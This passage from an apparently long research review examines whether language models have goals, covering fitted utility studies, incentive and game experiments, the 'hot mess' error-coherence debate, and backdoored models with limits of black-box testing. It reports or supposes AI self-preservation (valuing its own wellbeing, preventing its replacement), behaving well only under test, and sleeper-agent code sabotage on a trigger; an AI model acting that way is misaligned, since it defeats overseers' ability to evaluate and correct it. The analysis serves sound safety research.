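where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and the two variances add up to 1, for example, the model should pick x 84 percent of the time.

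Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models and found that the fitted utilities predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x), compared with 25 percent if a coin flip decided each pair. As models became more capable, the utility they gave a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected-utility maximization requires. Probes could also recover the utilities from larger models' activations with almost the same accuracy as the fitted scale.

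Besides A-or-B questions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open ones, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. They compared each reply with the utilities they had fitted to the possible answers. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models already have value systems in a meaningful sense.

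The claims that attracted most attention concerned exchange rates between lives. For each group of people, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved. Suppose that a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and that b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, saving ten Americans then has the same utility as saving one Japanese person. This is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues reported for the model GPT-4o. They also reported a rate of about ten Christian lives to one atheist life, and found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

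These rates are very sensitive to a, which measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people saved. If a were 0.5, the same difference of 2.3 would imply a rate of 100 to 1. A mild preference between groups can therefore imply an extreme exchange rate if the model responds only weakly to the number saved.

### Objections to the fitted utilities

Critics pointed out that the order of the options sometimes mattered more than the options themselves. When two outcomes were close in utility, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues replied, in a later appendix to the paper, that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in both orders.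 Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities predict held-out answers better across many models.

This is a good reply to the claim that the models have no preferences at all, but it is less helpful for predicting a particular decision. Outside the experiment, a model usually gets the options once, in one order, so a bias that averages out over two orders can decide the result.

Another objection was that a person forced to choose might reject the question's premise but pick an option anyway, and that the answer might have little to do with what they would do in a real emergency. The lead author replied that behavioural economists commonly use forced choices, and that a random-utility model correctly treats arbitrary answers as indifference. This is true of answers that vary at random or with the order of the options. But even a language model that answers hypothetical questions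 consistently could behave differently when something depends on its choice.

The exchange rates depended heavily on wording. A critic reran the experiments with the published code but had each option also state what would happen to the people in the other. For example, a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims became a choice between saving the Christians while the Muslims died and saving the Muslims while the Christians died. GPT-4o's rate fell from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, and from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The rankings of the groups in these comparisons stayed the same.

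The critic suspected that the models had rated the original options as pieces of news. Hearing that someone has recovered from malaria is good news if they live in a country where the disease is common. If they live where it is almost unknown, we also learn that someone there caught it, which is worrying. A model could therefore rate the report from the first country higher without valuing either life more.

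The lead author accepted that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world implied by news, but replied that the explicit version describes different states, so the utilities need not match. He thought terminal illness avoided the problem with malaria because it exists everywhere. He also said that letting models reason first brought the rates much closer to 1, and agreed that the models do not contain a single utility function. These answers are reasonable if the aim is to describe how a model responds to a particular question. They are a weaker defence of the claim that GPT-4o is willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because a trade means that one group lives and the other dies, and the critic's wording makes this explicit.

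Mazeika and colleagues had also tested their results by translating the questions into six other languages, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options, and placing the questions inside long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but an exchange rate can change a lot even when the correlation is high. Suppose a model's utility for saving 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people from either of two groups is ln N plus a constant for the group. If the difference between the constants shrinks enough to lower the exchange rate from 5.9 to 1.4, the correlation between the old and new utilities is still 0.96, because the number of people saved accounts for most of the variation.

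The most basic disagreement was about whether anything in the paper counted as utility maximization. Critics argued that the models had only answered questions about hypothetical choices, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The lead author replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does. This is fair if the model's job is to give advice. But many language models now also write code and operate other software, and we need separate evidence that their utilities predict how they do that work.

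### Tests with investment portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster studied twelve models in a setting where some answers are clearly worse than others. Each model chose between portfolios described by their expected return and their risk, measured by standard deviation. It answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

A language model picks its next word using scores called logits. It applies the exponential rule from the calculation of MEG, with logits in place of utilities and 1/τ in place of β, where τ is a setting called temperature. A higher τ makes the choice more random. Buchanan and Foster point out that economists use the same rule for people whose utilities vary at random in a certain way, so one can treat the scores for "A" and "B" as utilities. Evidence of a preference comes from checking whether the scores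 follow the rules that a stable preference would follow. The equivalence alone is not evidence, since the exponential rule also covers a model's choice between "the" and "a".

The models passed the checks that depended on the economic content of the options. They nearly always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above its rival, and their rankings of three portfolios were almost always consistent. They did worse when Buchanan and Foster changed features that should not matter. In one check, the labels "A" and "B" referred to the same portfolio. The score, from 0 to 1, was 1 minus the difference between the rates at which a model picked each label, so a model that picked "A" 70 percent of the time and "B" 30 percent would score 0.6. In another, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the other two. A model that had chosen between the original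 two at odds of 3 to 2 should still do so, but the extra option often changed the odds.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of options is relatively stable but the strength of its preferences is not. This instability matters little when one option is much better than the other. When they are close, reordering the options or adding an irrelevant one can reverse the choice. The instability is also a problem for exchange rates between lives, which depend on the strength of preferences and not just their order.

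They then estimated how much each model dislikes risk by assuming the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. For example, one portfolio might have a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another 12 and 20 percent. With these figures written as decimals, a model should take the safer portfolio if its β is above 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.7. All twelve models were risk averse, but by different amounts, so two companies' models can recommend different portfolios from the same menu.

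Researchers can also train preferences into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained another model to match the votes of a simulated assembly of US citizens, and tested it on questions held out of training. But both tests used the same kind of choices as the training, so a model might have learned new answers to one type of question without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

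### Offering models what they prefer

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether language models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. A goal-level description based on the fitted utilities predicts that they will. The rival, policy-level description is that the models have learned a consistent way of answering questions about outcomes, and that this habit doesn't affect how well they write.

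They studied seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering* on four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. This gave 28 fitted scales, which on average predicted 94.4 percent of choices between pairs that the researchers had held back, with the worst scale predicting 88.9 percent. For a given group, the models almost always ranked saving more individuals above saving fewer.

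Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own scale and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

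There were 8,400 such comparisons. More than half ended in a tie, and Zhou and Ackerman calculated the win rates from the rest. To find out whether the tasks and judges could detect a change in quality at all, they also tried other differences between prompts:

| Prompt whose win rate is shown | Compared with | Win rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a dispreferred outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
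| Urges the model to do its very best | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

Urging the models to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while promising a preferred outcome had a clear effect in none. Urging also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, compared with fewer than two words for the promise. The promise came closest to a positive result on grant abstracts, where it won 53.8 percent of the time, but the interval of 49.5 to 58.3 percent included 50 percent.

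Several further checks supported this result. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably raise the win rate, though the rate was highest, at 57.3 percent, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. Turning on the models' reasoning for the essays made no difference. In smaller checks on maths, coding and general-knowledge questions with known answers, Zhou and Ackerman also found no reliable advantage for preferred outcomes.

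### What the null result can show

The exhortation raised the win rate about 27 percentage points above chance, so the models could produce work that the judges liked better. This null result therefore can't be explained by judges who couldn't tell good work from bad, or by models that were already doing their best. Any average effect of the preferred outcomes on the win rate was probably below four percentage points.

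Zhou and Ackerman also found that even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with no promised outcome. This result answers an objection that a defender of the fitted utilities could raise to the earlier comparison, which is that most of the dispreferred outcomes were still good. Saving one person is worse than saving sixty, but it is worth writing a good essay for, so a maximizer should do its best in both cases if effort has no downside for it. But such a maximizer should also write better when lives depend on the result than when nothing does.

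The defender could also say that the models did not believe in the sponsor. A person who thinks a prize is fictional has no reason to work for it, however much they want it. The lower quality under harmful outcomes is some evidence that the models did not simply ignore the promise. But training makes models reluctant to help with harmful requests, and mentioning a harmful cause might trigger that reluctance even if the model does not believe the cause will receive money. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure whether the models believed the promise, so this explanation remains possible.

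It is also possible that the models wanted to win but misjudged what would impress the judges. When exhorted, the models wrote longer texts, mostly with rarer words, and the judges tended to prefer both. Without the exhortation, a model might have thought its usual style was best, and it might have taken the exhortation as a request for a more elaborate one. This explanation would let us keep attributing the goal of winning to the models by adding a false belief, as with KataGo and the looped groups, but here nobody has separate evidence that the models held the belief.

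Zhou and Ackerman infer that a worrying preference in a questionnaire is not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for the tasks they studied, but it would be risky to extend it to every use of a model. Earlier work they cite, by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. If a hospital used a model to rank patients for treatment, the model would be comparing outcomes, much as it does in the questionnaire. A bias between nationalities could affect that ranking even if it never affects the quality of the essays the model writes.

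The experiment also had limits that Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge. They left out the most advanced models because of cost, and preferences might have more influence in situations they did not test. Each task was a single piece of writing, so a model could not bring about the preferred outcome in any other way.

### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares three open models' choices in questionnaires with their choices in games, where a model's decisions affect its own payoff. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The questionnaires were fifteen sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide money with another person or how much to give up for the environment.

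Abels and colleagues described both kinds of behaviour with the same utility function. If X is the model's own payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment, then, apart from a constant scale,

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight given to the partner, q is the dislike of inequality and v is the weight on the environment. They estimated these weights together with several kinds of imperfection, including random errors, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move. This let them avoid treating every mistake as a preference, but how they separated preferences from mistakes still depends on which mistakes they allowed for, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies.

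In one of the games, each player has 10 tokens and decides how many to contribute. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a player with a = 0.5 gains 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15 units of utility per token contributed, so they should contribute everything. A player with a = 0 loses 0.5 units per token and should contribute nothing.

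The questionnaires implied that a was about one half for all three models, so we would expect them to care about their partners as much as about themselves. In the games, the estimated a was close to zero. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the questionnaires.

To check whether this affected predictions, Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire utilities to predict choices in the last round of each game, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the utilities predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the contribution game, where they kept much more than their questionnaire answers implied.

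Utilities that Abels and colleagues fitted in one game helped predict choices in the other games. So a fitted utility function can predict choices beyond those used to fit it, despite the failure of the questionnaires. But the games resembled one another more than they resembled the questionnaires. In each game, the model played several rounds against a partner whose rule it knew, and received a payoff in tokens. A simple policy-level rule, such as "in anything that looks like a game, try to collect tokens", might explain much of the transfer between games and also the failure to transfer from the questionnaires.

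The models followed assigned goals more consistently. Abels and colleagues wrote instructions for 24 characters with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment or sharing equally. For the characters with defined priorities, the weights estimated from play correlated with the intended weights at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game, and at 0.83 in the questionnaires. But the match was sometimes poor. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource that can run out.

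### Transfer and desire

High accuracy on held-out pairs, such as the 94.4 percent in Zhou and Ackerman's study, shows that a utility function summarizes many answers compactly. By the standard of Dennett's dots, this counts as a real achievement, because a list of 150 utilities can predict thousands of comparisons. However, the held-out pairs have the same format as the pairs used for fitting, so a policy that answers such questions consistently and affects nothing else would pass this test as easily as a system that pursued the outcomes.

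Transfer is a better test of whether a fitted utility works as a goal-level model. Researchers fit the utility in one setting, then use it unchanged to predict behaviour in another setting where a rival description predicts something else. The utilities had some success on Mazeika's open questions, a modest version of this test, and almost none in the writing competition. In the study by Abels and colleagues, the questionnaires gave the wrong balance between a model's own payoff and its partner's, but utilities fitted in one game remained useful in others. These results come from different models and settings, so they do not establish how far such utilities transfer in general, but they do mean that we should not assume transfer to a new kind of task without testing it.

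In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models have internal representations of the world, but left open whether their dispositions to act are robust enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires. A disposition to answer "A" when a text mentions more lives saved is not very robust if it disappears when the model could save lives by writing well.

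Whether that rules out desire depends partly on what a desire is taken to be. On Dennett's later view, a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it reliably predicts many kinds of behaviour, which the fitted utilities have so far failed to do. If a desire is instead an internal state that causes action, it matters whether the utilities that probes can read from a model's activations influence anything besides its answers. Researchers could test this by changing those activations while the model writes for the competition and checking whether its work improves.

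A different desire, such as wanting to follow the prompt, may fit these models better. This would explain why exhortation and assigned characters had large effects while the promised outcomes did not. But we chose this goal after seeing the results, as with the lectern. To test it, one could promise a preferred outcome for work that departs slightly from the instructions. A model that wants to follow the prompt should keep to the instructions, and one that wants the outcome should depart from them.

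## Language-model agents on long tasks, and whether their errors follow a goal

A language model that fails at a long task may have pursued the wrong goal, or it may have pursued the right one and made random errors. If we run the task several more times, a model with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, while random errors should produce different failures and some successes.

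In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent models' errors are across repeated runs. The title refers to a conjecture by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the team, that more intelligent entities behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal.

### The share of error that varies between runs

The measure splits error into squared bias and variance, as in the comparison of take-the-best with regression, except that the variance here comes from giving the same model the same task again. The researchers define error-incoherence as

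variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the target is 0 and four runs give 4, 4, 4 and 4. The average is 4, so the squared bias is 16, the variance is 0, and variance's share of the error is 0. If the runs instead give 4, −4, 4 and −4, the average is 0, so the bias is 0, the variance is 16 and the share is 1. The mean squared error is 16 in both cases. The share therefore shows what kind of errors a model makes, but not how large or frequent they are.

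### Longer runs and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. All date from 2025 and write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times.

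On every kind of task, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this by splitting the runs on each question at their median length. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer runs, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

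Longer reasoning is a useful warning sign of less consistent errors, but it may not cause them. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also slightly lowered the share for all except Sonnet 4.

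The effect of size depended on the experiment. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasizes the cases where larger models did worse. He points to the Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 to 27 billion weights. As they grew, the share of their error due to variance fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. One of the paper's authors replied that size does not consistently make errors more coherent, which is a more modest and better supported claim.

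There is also a problem with using the share to compare models of different ability. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, report that it sometimes gives results opposite to standard intuition, and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. We can see how this might happen with the Brier score, one of the error measures in the original paper. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability p. Then

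error = 2(1 − p), bias² = 2(1 − p)², and variance / error = p.

A model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a share of 0.9, and one that is wrong 90 percent of the time gets 0.1, even though both give their usual answer equally often. Over a set of questions, a more accurate model can still get a lower share if most of its remaining errors are on questions it always gets wrong.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

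The researchers also built a small experiment in which they knew the goal. They took a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

whose lowest point is b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another, so it resembles a long, narrow valley. A hand-written program walked downhill from many starting points, taking steps of fixed length. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to predict its next step from its current position, with all the numbers written as text. They then let each network follow its own predictions and measured how far it ended up from b.

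Bias and variance both fell as networks got larger, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Variance's share also rose as a network took more steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of actions.

RobertM answers that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability, since they lost the trajectory and stalled rather than heading for another destination. This seems right, and it weakens any comparison with a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The experiment is still some evidence about whether the average destination or the steadiness of the path improves first as networks grow. But every training example came from a program walking towards b, so the networks had little opportunity to do what the maze network did and learn a different objective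 that fitted the same data.

### Random slips and stable goals

Hägele and colleagues treat high bias as a sign of misalignment and high variance as a sign that a model is not acting consistently towards any goal. However, the outputs 4, −4, 4 and −4 could also come from a system that aims at 0 imprecisely. A broken device that always prints 4 pursues nothing, yet variance makes up none of its error. To attribute a goal, we need to know how behaviour responds to changed conditions, as well as how much it varies when conditions stay the same.

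*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes one way a model with a stable goal could make inconsistent errors. An agent reads an important instruction at the start of a coding task, but thousands of words later the instruction has little influence on its actions. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision where the agent went wrong. If the agent then acts correctly, it had lost information rather than acquired a different goal. If it still fails, researchers can give it an explicit chance to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both changes would count as evidence of bad values. The post predicts few such failures but reports no experiment.

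Varied behaviour can be optimal. In rock paper scissors, the best strategy against a strong opponent is to pick randomly among the three moves with equal probability. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that someone who counted every departure from the average move as noise would conclude that a perfect player was incoherent.

Another objection is that a rare but consistent error may matter more than frequent random ones. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 kinds of task. In 999 of them it fails at random on 5 percent of runs. In the remaining one it can prevent its own replacement, and it always does. If each failure scores 1 and each success 0, the total error is 999 × 0.05 + 1 = 50.95. Variance accounts for 999 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.45 of this, or 93 percent. If the agent never interfered with its replacement, variance would account for 95 percent, so the failure that most needs explaining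 changes the measure by two percentage points.

The author who replied to RobertM thought a low bias would still be reassuring, because any wrong goal the model pursued would vary between copies and over time, making it harder for errors to add up to a plan. Low bias is less reassuring when a single run can do serious harm, or when the tests leave out the situation in which the model fails consistently. A model that deliberately behaved well during tests would also show little bias in them. The author agreed that such a model would count as biased, since it consistently seeks an outcome nobody intended, but researchers could measure that bias only in situations where the behaviour appears.

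Another commenter argued that the results are relevant. A system that is very good at achieving its goal, but has the wrong goal, should fail consistently, because choosing at random among better and worse actions would not serve that goal. Finding mostly inconsistent failures is therefore some evidence against that kind of system. The commenter thought this was extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

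The research team accepted part of the criticism. One author said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and the team's revised blog post uses "error-incoherence". There, Hägele and colleagues still expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They add that this makes it relatively more important to avoid training models on badly chosen goals. But they believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, so their experiments do not test how a model behaves after training on a bad one.

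### Contradictions on short questions

Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent model may still answer differently from run to run because the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

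If a fraction pₖ of the answers takes position k, the spread is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and eᴴ is the effective number of positions. This number is 1 if all twenty answers take the same position and 2 if they split evenly between two. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard models averaged 1.06, which is much more consistent than the results on long tasks might suggest. The two studies measure different things, and models can hold stable positions on short questions and still make scattered mistakes in a long piece of work.

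The same test gave much worse results for models that researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad examples to study how misaligned AI might behave. This training raised H by 0.10 to 0.85. When asked 20 times to describe itself, a model trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another model, which others had reported as adopting Adolf Hitler's persona, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". A goal-level description that treats it as Hitler predicts its answer to "Who are you?" but not to "Who am I?". Saying only that it mentions Hitler in many contexts accounts for both answers.

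Some of this loss of coherence may reflect general damage from the training, since the two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored coherence in models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

### An agent with a map of its grid

If a task is simple enough, researchers can compare each move a language model makes with the best one. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a whole grid as text, reasoned, and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. Its moves were optimal 97.3 percent of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7 percent on 15 × 15 grids. All its moves were optimal in open grids of any size, but only 66.6 percent were in the most maze-like grids.

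The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on performance. This supports describing the model as trying to reach the goal rather than as having a habit of moving in particular directions. The model also fetched a key to open a door in its way in all 100 runs.

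When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. If the model were pursuing only the goal and made random errors, some would lead towards the key by chance, but we would not expect them to favour it so strongly. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from other text that keys lead to progress in games. A policy-level description that includes the model's tendency to move towards keys predicts the errors here better than one that assumes only the goal and uniform noise.

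Probes of the model's activations recovered an approximate map of the grid. A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares. On average, it placed the goal within two squares of its true position, even on the largest grids. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. Among moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore be sensible moves based on a false belief about the grid. But some random mistakes will also look sensible on an inaccurate map, so this figure probably overstates how many errors false beliefs explain. Overall, the real grid still predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did.

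A second set of probes tested for plans. They predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before it reasoned and 66.5 percent afterward. They predicted the first five moves exactly at most 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent after it, as if the model kept only the information it needed for its next step.

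Both the behavioural and the internal evidence indicate that the model uses the approximate position of the goal. On larger grids, its moves and the decoded positions both become less accurate. But the evidence that this internal map causes the moves is weak. Replacing activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it in all layers at once, whereas edits to a single layer redirected the Sokoban network.

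### Lack of ability and lack of effort

Arghal's probes can excuse a bad move by finding a false belief behind it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead make allowance for what a model is able to do. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

A weak model that does its best scores 1, and a strong model that doesn't try scores close to 0. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, by contrast, cannot distinguish a model that lacks the ability to succeed from one that has the ability but doesn't use it.

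In one task, a model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent. The model can measure the blocks any number of times. For an 8-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2 centimetres.

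To test how well each model can measure, the researchers also asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well in the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the real ones 16.2. GD is then 1.2/2, or 0.6.

Most of the eight models tested did not make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores are a poor guide to current agents, because these models are now old and the researchers left out reasoning models, since those models often made up the environment's replies. The method is still useful, because we can tell little from a low score on a hard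 task alone about whether a model was trying.

A low goal-directedness (GD) score does not identify what went wrong. The model might be pursuing a different goal, such as finishing quickly, or it might be worse at combining skills than at using them one at a time. The calculation counts the second problem as a lack of goal-directedness, although one could equally call it a missing ability.

### Forecasting with a goal or with an error rate

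If an agent has the right goal but makes random errors, we can still predict how its behaviour will respond to many changes. It should take a new route when the goal moves and fetch a key when a door blocks the way. Combining several attempts should also help, because random errors partly cancel out. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 16, averaging four answers cuts the total error from 20 to 8, but averaging more answers can't cut it below 4. An agent can rarely average over attempts when its actions can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

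The agent's goal alone isn't enough to predict how often it will fail. A policy-level record of its error rates by task length and type is a better predictor. For example, if an agent tries to finish every task but each step has an independent 1 percent chance of an error it can't repair, it will finish about 90 percent of 10-step tasks but only about 37 percent of 100-step tasks.

An error rate or a goal inferred from one set of tasks may be wrong for another. The error rate is also a poor guide when the agent keeps reaching the same unwanted result. Researchers can then block the usual route to that result and run the task again. If the agent finds another route, a different goal is the better explanation, and we should expect it to keep finding new routes. If it fails at the blocked step, a fixed habit would explain the errors just as well.

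## Backdoored language models and what ordinary testing cannot show

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a rare input, the trigger, is present. For example, a language model might write sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it writes code with a security hole. Anyone who tests this model without the phrase will see an ordinary, helpful assistant. In the earlier cases, researchers could separate two descriptions of a network by changing the conditions until the descriptions predicted different behaviour. With a backdoor, only adding the trigger does this, and the tester doesn't know what the trigger is.

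### Two networks with the same test results

Suppose that network C is clean, and that network B behaves exactly like C on every input without the trigger. We receive one of them and think there is a 1 percent chance that it is B. We then run a series of tests, none of which contains the trigger. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | tests) / P(C | tests) = [P(B) / P(C)] × [P(tests | B) / P(tests | C)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, equals 1 because both networks give every output in the tests with the same probability. The odds on B therefore stay at 1 to 99, however many of these tests we run.

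In practice, a tester would consider many possible triggers. A clean result on an input that contains one of them rules out that backdoor but doesn't change how likely the others are relative to a clean network. If the tests cover triggers that account for half of the 1 percent chance of a backdoor, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent. More tests of the same triggers won't lower it further.

This applies to every model fitted to the test results, whether or not it includes a goal. A utility function that fits C's answers fits B's equally well. The two networks would get the same scores as agents and devices, and the same maximum entropy goal-directedness, because those calculations use only inputs and outputs. A table of responses or an error rate would not distinguish them either.

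Dennett's compression standard doesn't help either. "It tries to help, with one exception" is hardly longer than "it tries to help", so by that standard the helpful goal is a real pattern in B's behaviour. This gives little reassurance if the exception is the only behaviour that does serious harm. But B and C must differ internally, so evidence about their mechanisms can have a likelihood ratio other than 1.

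### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Tests that find no failures put an upper limit on the failure rate if they are a random sample of the queries that users will send. If a fraction p of queries produces the failure, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. For 10,000 tests, this chance is 5 percent when p is about ln 20 / 10,000, or 0.0003, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, 10,000 tests would find a failure more than 95 percent of the time.

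A service that answers ten million queries a day could stay within this limit and still fail 3,000 times a day. Its makers would need about 30 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure a day. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general rule that catching a behaviour of frequency ε with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests.

The limit no longer holds when the trigger is more common in use than in testing. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. Let ε be the trigger's frequency in the tests and δ its frequency in use. Clean tests put a limit on ε but none on δ. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the risk in use from m tests, there is some model for which the average error is at least

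(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ,

where L is the extra loss when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the car always fails in snow and never otherwise, so L is 1. If snow affects 20 percent of the owner's trips but only one test in a million, the average error after 10,000 tests can be about five percentage points. Another 10,000 tests would hardly reduce it.

If an adversary chooses the input, the trigger's frequency in the tests doesn't predict how often it will appear in use, because someone who knows the trigger can put it in every query. A trained opponent can similarly steer a Go program into a blind spot that nobody planted.

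Testers can also choose their inputs, but this may not help much. Srivastava considers triggers scattered at random over a fraction ε of all inputs. Even if a tester uses earlier answers to choose each query, the chance of hitting a trigger in m queries is at most mε. If ε is one in a billion, a million queries have at most a 0.1 percent chance of hitting one. Triggers that people choose are probably less random, so a tester who can guess what an attacker would want may do better.

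### Planted behaviour and safety training

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published experiments on language models that they had trained to behave well until a cue in the prompt indicated that the models were in use rather than in training. When the cue was present, some of the models put security flaws into code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that the planted behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training, including training on good answers, training on human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way, but this could even teach a model to hide its trigger.

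As the selection argument implies, safety training that never includes the trigger doesn't favour C over B. It could still remove the backdoor by accident, because it changes weights that the backdoor may also depend on. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether this happens.

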